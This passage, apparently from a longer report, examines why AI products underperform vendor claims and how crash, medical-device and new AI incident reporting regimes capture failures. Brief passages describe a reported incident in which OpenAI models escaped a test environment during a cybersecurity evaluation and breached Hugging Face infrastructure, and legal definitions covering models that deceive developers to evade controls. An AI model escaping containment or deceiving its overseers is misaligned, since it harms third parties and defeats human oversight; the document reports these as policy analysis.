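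Outsiders rarely know which results a vendor has withheld, so direct evidence is scarce. Academic papers show what an omission can look like. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a model that scored 100% internally, but whose researchers did not separately report its result at another site. There may be an innocent reason, but the 100% is of little use without the result from the other site.

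Leaving out some results can also make a score less misleading. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened coding benchmarks for problems that its Opus 4.7 model might have memorized and excluded those problems from its headline scores.

### When the gap is an artifact

Sometimes a product appears to do worse in the field only because it was measured differently. Google's mammography system found either 91.3% or 54.1% of cancers in the same set of past mammograms, depending on which cancers were counted. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and reported both figures.

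| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI would have found |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

If a vendor quoted the figure in the first row and a hospital measured the one in the last, performance would appear to drop by 37 points. The opposite problem arises when the vendor uses the more lenient definition, as ShotSpotter does when counting false alerts.

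The first row also favors the human comparator because it includes only cancers that the screening service found, so an AI system could at best match the service. Of all 2,001 cancers, the first human reader found 43.7%, about 10 percentage points less than the AI. Tesla's choice of crash data, by contrast, biased its comparison in favor of the product.

Human work can fail a strict standard too. METR's study of AI-written code found a 24-point shortfall after adjusting for rejected human code. Without that adjustment, the shortfall would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of the unadjusted shortfall came from the strictness of the standard.

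Publicity can make a product seem to get worse when the record consists of voluntary reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people typically report few of the problems they have with medical devices, so the number of reports has plenty of room to rise. If staff report 5% of 1,000 failures in one year, and news coverage prompts them to report 15% of the same number the next, the count rises from 50 to 150 even though the product hasn't changed.

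### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator should first recalculate the test and field figures using the same definition and comparator, because changing the product won't fix a gap caused by differences in measurement. If a gap remains, each possible cause needs a different check.

| Cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Apply the test's results for severe and mild cases to the clinic's mix | Publish results by severity |
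| Equipment or data entry | Compare machines at one threshold; give the product complete inputs | Train on the missing equipment; improve the questions users answer |
| Leaked test data | Retest on new or altered questions | Replace the test |
| Threshold | See whether AUC held while the alert rate changed | Reset the threshold locally |
| Over-reliance or ignored advice | Compare the product's output with the user's final decision | Change the training or the display |
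| Updates and drift | Rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update; plot alerts by date | Undo the update, recalibrate or retrain |
| Selective publication | Ask for every test the vendor ran | Register tests in advance |

Several causes may contribute at once. If the clinic in the case-mix example measured a sensitivity of 65%, its case mix would account for 17.5 points of the 23-point loss, leaving the evaluator to explain the other 5.5.

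Some checks don't require waiting for diagnoses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares recent images, and the product's outputs for them, with a reference set. If the two differ, the method estimates how common the disease now is, resamples the reference set to match, and compares again. If the difference disappears, only prevalence has changed; otherwise, the images have changed too. With 250 mammography exams, checking the outputs alone detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while most methods that compared the images detected at least 80%.

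Recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence. But if a new scanner caused the shift, the same correction can make the product's probabilities much less accurate. The method also can't measure how much accuracy the product has lost, and it might misclassify a milder mix of cases as a change in the images.

An evaluator who has confirmed diagnoses can estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from each cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) did this for models that look for tumours in tissue slides, training a separate model at each of five hospitals and testing it at the other four. Most of the lost accuracy came from differences in the images, and little from differences in how images related to diagnoses. This suggests training on more varied slides, since a new threshold would leave most of the problem in place.

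## What do mandatory device and crash reports reveal?

Telling those causes apart requires data that vendors usually hold, and two US agencies make companies report some of it. NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, and the FDA collects reports on medical devices that malfunction or may have harmed someone. Both agencies use the reports mainly to look for defects.

| | Crashes (NHTSA) | Medical devices (FDA) |
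|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash of a certain severity with the system on, or on shortly before | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again |
| Who must file | Companies that NHTSA names in the order | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| Deadline | Five days for severe crashes; the 15th of the next month for others | 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days if they must act urgently; 10 working days for hospitals |
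| What the public sees | Monthly data files, with up to three fields withheld | Monthly updates to MAUDE, without patients' names or trade secrets |
| Exposure | None | None |

In both systems, a company must report an event even if it only suspects, or has only heard an allegation, that its product was involved. Agencies therefore learn about problems early, but a report doesn't show that the product was at fault.

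### The crash rules since 2025

The current crash rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice about renewing it. A company must report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An attempt to switch the system on in that time also counts, even if the system did not turn on. NHTSA kept the 30-second window in 2026 because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and drivers can be confused about which mode the car is in.

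The order is stricter for automated driving systems, which include robotaxis, than for driver assistance. The table shows when a company must report each kind of crash.

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
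| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Within five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A robotaxi that scrapes a pole and does $300 of damage generates a report, but one that another car bumps at a red light, with the same damage, doesn't. NHTSA designed the reporting threshold to filter out many crashes in which the automated vehicle was stationary. The agency accepts that a stationary vehicle can contribute to a crash, but found that reports of minor bumps rarely helped its investigations.

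Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small. The rules now exclude some minor crashes, so researchers who compare counts from before and after that date could mistake the rule change for an improvement in safety. If 30 of a fleet's 100 crashes a year are small bumps from other vehicles, its reported count would fall by 30% under the new rules, even if it drove the same way.

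The 2025 changes also gave companies more time to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist, which they previously had to do within one day. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a notable crash. The longer deadline probably does little to hinder investigators.

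A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What a company doesn't know, it doesn't report

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when a company receives "notice" of it from any source and in any form, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint. But NHTSA doesn't require a company that has filed a report to look for further details, and a company that never hears of a crash doesn't have to report it.

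Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal crash investigators called a month after the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, described both cases in its comments to NHTSA. Ford's cars sent the company data on how the system performed, but Ford hadn't designed that data link to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any company that can receive such data responsible for finding and reporting crashes.

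That change would make carmakers' counts easier to compare. Tesla now files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert thinks Tesla's systems drive more miles than any rival's, and Tesla's cars can alert the company to a crash automatically, so the 85% doesn't show that Tesla's cars crash more often.

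Automatic alerts can also fail when a violent crash destroys the equipment that sends them, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla would still have to report such a crash if it heard about it another way. But the company's safety statistics rely on automated data, so they could be missing some of the worst crashes.

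### Why NHTSA refused to collect more

NHTSA asked for comments on the order in March 2026 and received 14. Several asked the agency to require more information, but it declined in its May notice. The notice described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and said the order isn't currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

IIHS had asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency argued that doing so would change the order's focus and make complying more work. NHTSA can request mileage if it needs it for an investigation.

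The extra work of reporting mileage might be modest. NHTSA estimates that companies spend about two hours on each crash report and 19,208 hours a year on the order as a whole. If 110 companies each spent another two hours a month on a mileage statement, the annual total would rise by 2,640 hours, or 14%. The new total would still be far below the 31,319 hours that NHTSA estimated for the previous version of the order. Two hours may be realistic for a robotaxi operator, which already tracks its fleet, but it is much less realistic for a carmaker that can't tell remotely when its customers use driver assistance.

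IIHS also suggested reducing the work by requiring companies to report only the kinds of crashes that human drivers report to the police. Companies would file far fewer reports, and the data would be easier to compare with human driving. For less serious crashes that might point to a defect, companies could use a shorter form. IIHS also asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash, since researchers currently have to sort through duplicates that sometimes contradict one another.

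NHTSA also decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the added work. It relies on complaints and news coverage to learn of dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The senators want companies to report events that the order leaves out, including traffic violations, sudden unplanned stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school buses.

Crash reports can miss many traffic violations, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone generates no report. When NHTSA was examining whether Tesla's FSD broke traffic laws, for example by failing to respond properly to signals, it had 62 complaints, four news reports and only 14 reports under the order that might be relevant.

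A general duty to report near misses would be hard to define, though. One company might count every time a car brakes hard, and another only the times a car passes within inches of a pedestrian, so differences between their counts would reflect their definitions more than their cars' driving. The senators' list is more practical, because it's fairly clear whether a car passed a stopped school bus.

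NHTSA also refused a third request, from some commenters, for an independent check on what companies report. The agency replied that checking would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. The argument about delay is persuasive for the first report of a crash, but it doesn't rule out auditing a sample of reports months later.

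The senators mainly object that a company can comply fully with the order while publishing misleading safety statistics. They asked NHTSA to collect the data and methods behind any safety claim a company makes publicly, and to explain by July 6 whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims. In its May notice, the agency had treated marketing as outside the proceeding's scope.

Lin and colleagues partly agree with each side. Like NHTSA, they say that data collected to monitor defects can't be used to rank companies. But they add that the company running a system usually has both the best mileage data and an interest in the result. They propose an "evaluation contract" that would fix each part of a claim, such as the exposure and the comparator, before anyone interprets the data. NHTSA's refusal makes such a contract harder to fulfil for companies that, unlike Waymo, don't publish their mileage.

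Companies must report under the order for three years from its issue in April 2025, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a separate plan for rules on assessing the safety of automated driving systems. The rules would include measures for predicting and tracking safety outcomes, so they might eventually provide the comparison that the order doesn't.

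### Tesla's redactions

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating where its maker intended, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA still sees the full text. It asks companies to mark only the words that need protection, and its chief counsel can reject a request.

Lambert, writing for Electrek, found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Lambert has been linking the reports to particular fatal crashes by matching the remaining fields, which include the city, month, time and speed, with local news coverage. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November.

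This method can establish that a driver-assistance system was on around the time of a death, which the original news coverage may not have mentioned, but not what the system did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which a Tesla was stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. The public can't tell why either car had stopped, because Tesla redacted the reasons. The method also works only for crashes that made the news, so it reveals little about less serious ones.

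Tesla has argued that publishing its crash narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use them to judge its progress. It also withheld the narratives from its robotaxi reports until May 2026, when it released all 17. These can be used to test how much the narratives matter. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each one, and the summaries fall into four groups.

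| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit a stationary object or parked vehicle while driving itself | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 |

The narratives showed that Tesla's software was not to blame for most of the crashes, but they also revealed a weakness in seeing obstacles that the counts had hidden. In six crashes, the car hit an object, such as a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, or an electrical pole behind the car as it reversed. In one of the six, a burst tire touched a curb while the car was pulling over, which is little evidence of how well the software sees obstacles.

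Tesla wrote these accounts itself, and nobody outside the company has checked them all. They contain the kind of detail that a competitor had long made public in its own reports. Electrek notes that every other operator of automated vehicles had been publishing its narratives all along, which weakens the argument that companies need secrecy to compete.

### The Avride investigation

The order has worked well as an early warning in at least one recent case. Avride, a company that tests self-driving cars in Texas, began carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber in December 2025, with an employee in the driver's seat. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation because of the crash reports Avride had filed. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury in a fleet of about 200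 vehicles.

Investigators watched video of every crash and saw Avride's cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. They didn't need the fleet's mileage to recognize this pattern, so the case supports NHTSA's view that crash reports can reveal defects without any measure of exposure. A safety problem that showed up only as a slightly higher rate of ordinary crashes would be much harder to spot this way.

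Outsiders can also easily miscount the crashes in this case. NHTSA's document cites 18 report numbers for the 16 crashes, because three of the numbers belong to versions of the same report. In a later filing, Avride referred to 21 incidents without explaining the difference.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could steer a car into the next lane without leaving enough room for other vehicles, sometimes too suddenly for the employee to intervene. Avride had fixed this with three updates released between January and March. The last reached the whole fleet on April 27, nine days before the investigation opened.

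NHTSA's investigation therefore didn't cause the main fix. It did lead Avride to review the incidents together, formally acknowledge a safety defect and describe it in a public document. Avride was also adding a collision warning for its employees by then. The recall covers only the lane-change problem, but NHTSA was also investigating cars that hit objects or failed to slow down.

For its review, Avride consulted its records of near misses and times its employees took over. Companies may therefore already have much of the information that NHTSA considers too burdensome to require, although having such records is easier than turning them into standardized reports.

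Crash reports have also led to investigations of much larger fleets. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas. The investigation ran from October 2024 to March 2026 and examined whether FSD could detect when poor visibility had impaired it and warn the driver in time.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

The FDA's reporting system is much older than NHTSA's and covers every kind of medical device, from syringes to scanners. This breadth makes it harder to use to study AI. A crash report under NHTSA's order records whether the automated system was on, but a device report on a scanner fault may not make clear whether the scanner's AI component played any part.

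In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by reading 429 reports about devices that use AI and judging whether AI might have contributed to each event.

| Judgement | Reports |
|---|---|
| AI may have contributed | 108 (25%) |
| Not enough information to tell | 148 (34%) |
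| No sign that AI contributed | 173 (40%) |

AI may have contributed to between 25% and 60% of the events, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it counts events in which a contribution from AI was possible but unproven.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined MAUDE reports for about 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. A device may have no reports because it works well, because few hospitals use it, or because its failures are hard to notice. Without exposure data, researchers can't tell from MAUDE which explanation is correct.

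### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Reports about it increased sharply after its maker, Acclarent (then owned by Johnson & Johnson), added a machine-learning feature in 2021.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events since. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two other patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries.

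Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denied that there was credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries. It argued that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Integra is right that a single report can't prove the AI caused an injury. Surgeons injured patients during sinus operations long before AI, and a report may contain only one person's suspicion. The increase from fewer than three reports a year to around 25 is more worrying, but like a rise in crash reports without mileage, it doesn't account for how much the device was used. If surgeons performed five times as many operations with TruDi after 2021, and became twice as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would have risen tenfold even if the AI had made no difference.

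To find out whether it did, researchers would need the number of operations before and after the change, and the injury rate in similar operations without TruDi. The system's logs might be even more useful. If they recorded where the software located an instrument, investigators could compare that with scans showing where the injury occurred. The reports can't replace this information, but they give the FDA a good reason to ask for it.

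### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because the maker or the FDA has concluded that something is wrong with the product. Hospitals don't always have to stop using a recalled device. The remedy may be a software update, as it was with Avride's cars.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices. The recalls involved 60 devices, about 6% of the total, with an average of three recalls each. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. More than 40% of the recalls happened within a year of the FDA authorizing the device.

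The timing suggests that some faults were present from the start and that better testing before sale might have caught them. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial behind them, but this is weak evidence that trials prevent recalls, because few AI devices of any kind have one. If 95% of all devices lacked a trial and trials had no effect, about 95% of recalled devices would lack one too. Researchers would need to compare recall rates for devices with and without clinical evidence, among devices of similar age, type and popularity.

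People find a device's faults only if they use it enough, so even a badly made product may never be recalled if it sits unused in most hospitals.

### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

Surgeons usually find out quickly when an instrument goes astray, but when software overlooks a tumour, the patient goes home with a normal result. Doctors may not find the cancer for a year or more, and the patient may have changed hospitals by then.

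Even after the diagnosis, someone has to go back to the old scan, see that the tumour was visible, check what the software displayed at the time, and decide that it contributed to the harm. A radiologist who also missed the tumour may regard it as a human error. In this invented example, software misses 100 tumours and the number of cases shrinks at each step:

| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| The software misses a tumour | 100 |
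| Doctors later diagnose it | 90 |
| Someone re-examines the old scan | 30 |
| Someone checks what the software displayed | 10 |
| Someone suspects that the software contributed | 4 |
| The hospital or maker files a report | 2 |

The FDA's definition of a malfunction makes such reports even less likely. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. If a maker specifies a sensitivity of 90%, software that misses 10 of every 100 tumours is performing as specified. The maker would still have to report a miss that may have contributed to a serious injury, but a single miss doesn't show whether the true sensitivity is 90% or 60%.

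Epic's original sepsis model failed in a way that individual reports would be unlikely to reveal. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with the records of every patient. Staff caring for a patient whose sepsis the model missed would have seen no alert, just as they would for a patient without sepsis.

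## Do the new AI incident laws and public databases expose more?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, and several public databases collect incidents from around the world. Like the US rules on crashes and medical devices, these laws deal with one event at a time, so they would probably miss a failure like that of Epic's original sepsis model. Most also leave out errors that cause no serious harm, even though frequent small errors can make a product much less accurate than its maker claims.

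### What companies must report

None of the laws defines "incident" in general, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Each defines a narrower category. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for certain sensitive uses, including some police work. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

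- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's law, SB 53, applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

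- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

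New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Applies on paper, but probably to few products |
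| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

The wording in the second row comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the New York deadline comes from Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

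Under the European Union's *Article 73* (2024), a company must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. NHTSA's crash order has a lower threshold, because an allegation that the automated system was on is enough.

### The EU's postponement

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the chapter that contains Article 73 still took effect on August 2, 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies therefore must report on a category of product that the law doesn't yet fully define.

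Lawyers could read the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act in more than one way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since August for AI in regulated products. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Act will cover stand-alone high-risk systems already on the EU market before December 2, 2027, only if their makers substantially modify them. That exemption probably extends to reporting, in which case the makers of most products now in use have no duty to report incidents under Article 73.

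The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, says the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor could therefore keep selling an old product for years without taking on the new duties, although AI companies update their software so often that many may lose the exemption.

The same regulation moves machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

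Few other governments have such laws. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also lists China, so the two papers may define mandatory reporting differently.

### Who can read the reports?

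The public can't read reports filed under any of these laws unless someone chooses to release them. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state requires public disclosure. California will produce an anonymized annual summary from 2027, but readers won't be able to use it to test a particular vendor's claim because it won't name products.

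The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), lists transparency and public trust among the purposes of reporting. Under the July 2026 changes, the EU's AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company broke the rules or when it accepts binding commitments from a company. The public may therefore learn about an incident that leads to such a decision, but not how many other incidents companies reported.

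Most public information about the first EU reports comes from voluntary statements. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the law required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats reporting as voluntary in this case and calls for stronger information-sharing rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report but might not require one for future incidents.

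The Article 55 duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also describes uncertainty about the reporting deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm. Nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm in the wiki case, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any.

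*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators may therefore be learning a good deal about how frontier models misbehave, which is useful for safety but has little to do with whether a plate reader or a cancer detector is as accurate as its vendor says.

### Would a wrong alert or a missed tumour count?

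The table applies the legal definitions to the kinds of failure found in hospitals, police forces and courts. It assumes that the EU's rules are fully in force and that New York's law has taken effect.

| Event | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A camera misreads a plate and a dispatcher catches the error | No | No |
| Police hold an innocent driver at gunpoint after a misread | Possibly, as a breach of rights | No |
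| Software misses a tumour and the patient dies | Probably under medical device rules instead | No |
| A lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented | No | No |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | No | No |
| A chatbot encourages a suicidal user, who then dies | Possibly, under Article 55 | Probably not |

None of Roseville's 1,011 misread plates led to a stop, so none would be a serious incident under the AI Act. Even a wrongful stop might not count, because the Act lists particular police uses as high-risk, such as judging the reliability of evidence, and plate reading and gunshot detection aren't obviously among them. *Serious incident reporting*, a guide from the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence, adds that an infringement of rights must be large in scale, which a single stop is not.

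A missed diagnosis fits the definition better, because the EU includes indirect harm. The guide gives the example of incorrect medical analysis that harms a patient through a doctor's later decision. But the AI Act as adopted in 2024 limits Article 73 reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, since the EU's device rules already require reports of serious harm. Someone would also have to discover that the software had missed the tumour.

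An invented citation can lose a client's case and get the lawyer fined, but neither outcome is likely to count as serious harm to property. The Act treats some AI for the administration of justice as high-risk, but that category covers tools that help judges, so it probably doesn't include a lawyer's research software.

Many small errors may never together qualify as a reportable incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for focusing on single failures and overlooking cumulative effects. The article mainly discusses AI systems that interact with one another, but the same criticism applies to a cancer detector that misses more cases than its maker claims.

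### How incidents get into public databases

Public databases use broader definitions than the laws. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC repository also includes events that could cause harm, but only once they become public. The OECD defines an incident as an event that led to harm, including violations of labour and intellectual property rights, but its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also records potential dangers.

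The OECD monitor finds incidents by scanning reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept submissions, which the AI Incident Database encourages with a leaderboard. An event is therefore usually recorded only if a journalist or a motivated volunteer notices it. Mengesha and colleagues say that such databases include too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. A wrongful arrest at gunpoint is likely to be recorded, while thousands of false alerts that waste officers' time may not be.

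Entries also vary greatly in how many harmful events they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the model's estimate of the number of harmful events behind those 12 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of these events came from two general entries, one of which concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

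The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. A reader could conclude that there were three cases in 2025 or more than 100,000, depending on the database and the counting rule.

Databases can also generate the publicity they depend on. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported the post's message as a study's finding.

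### Self-driving crashes in the news and in official filings

Abraham and colleagues tested how well news-based records track events. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 news reports. On average, an incident entered the database 170 days after it happened.

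The researchers compared the two records from January 2019 onward. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, so one count explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's counts by up to six months in either direction didn't produce a significant correlation, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

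They also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pattern of collisions in California's data changed at five points, and the database matched only two of them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because it includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, neither of which belongs in the state's filings. Journalists may also be right to ignore minor bumps. The paper puts the shared period at 85 months, although its dates span only 74, so the exact figures may be off. But the correlation is so weak that the number of news-based entries would be a poor way to judge whether self-driving cars are becoming safer.

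The number of database incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate wasn't statistically significant. If the rate had been steady, a trend at least that strong would have appeared by chance 27% of the time.

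### Why missing evidence doesn't prove a breach

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the same database to examine whether companies monitor their products. The researchers started with 1,365 incidents, removed scams, misinformation and other less relevant cases, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports for signs of the monitoring, reporting and other safeguards that the EU AI Act and two other frameworks call for.

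In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring after sale that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The study labels these incidents non-compliant, which goes too far for several reasons:

- The incidents predate August 2026, when the Act's chapter on monitoring and reporting took effect, and many products are still exempt.
- A company keeps its monitoring records in its own files, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention them.
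- The search relied mainly on keywords, and the researchers haven't yet checked its results against the judgment of legal experts.

The study is more cautious about the EU's data protection law, classifying 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence and only 4.1% as non-compliant. If it had treated missing information the same way under the AI Act, the 77.1% figure might have been far lower.

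News-based records are also likely to omit the faults that monitoring catches. Suppose a company's monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 faults before they hurt anyone, and users discover the other 100. If 20 of those reach the news, a database built from news reports would contain those 20 and none of the 900.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of faults and automated monitors found the rest, about 62%. Cloud faults are a different kind of incident, but the contrast suggests that public records greatly understate how often companies find their own problems.

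In the study, 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Some of this difference is circular, because the software used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so incidents that companies detected themselves were likely to count as compliant.

The 77.1% figure is still useful as a measure of how often someone reading the public record of these incidents couldn't tell whether the company had been checking its product at all.

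### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use such patchy data. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for two periods. If exposure grows faster than harm, harm per use has fallen, even if total harm has risen.

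They tried this on US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as a harmful event if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
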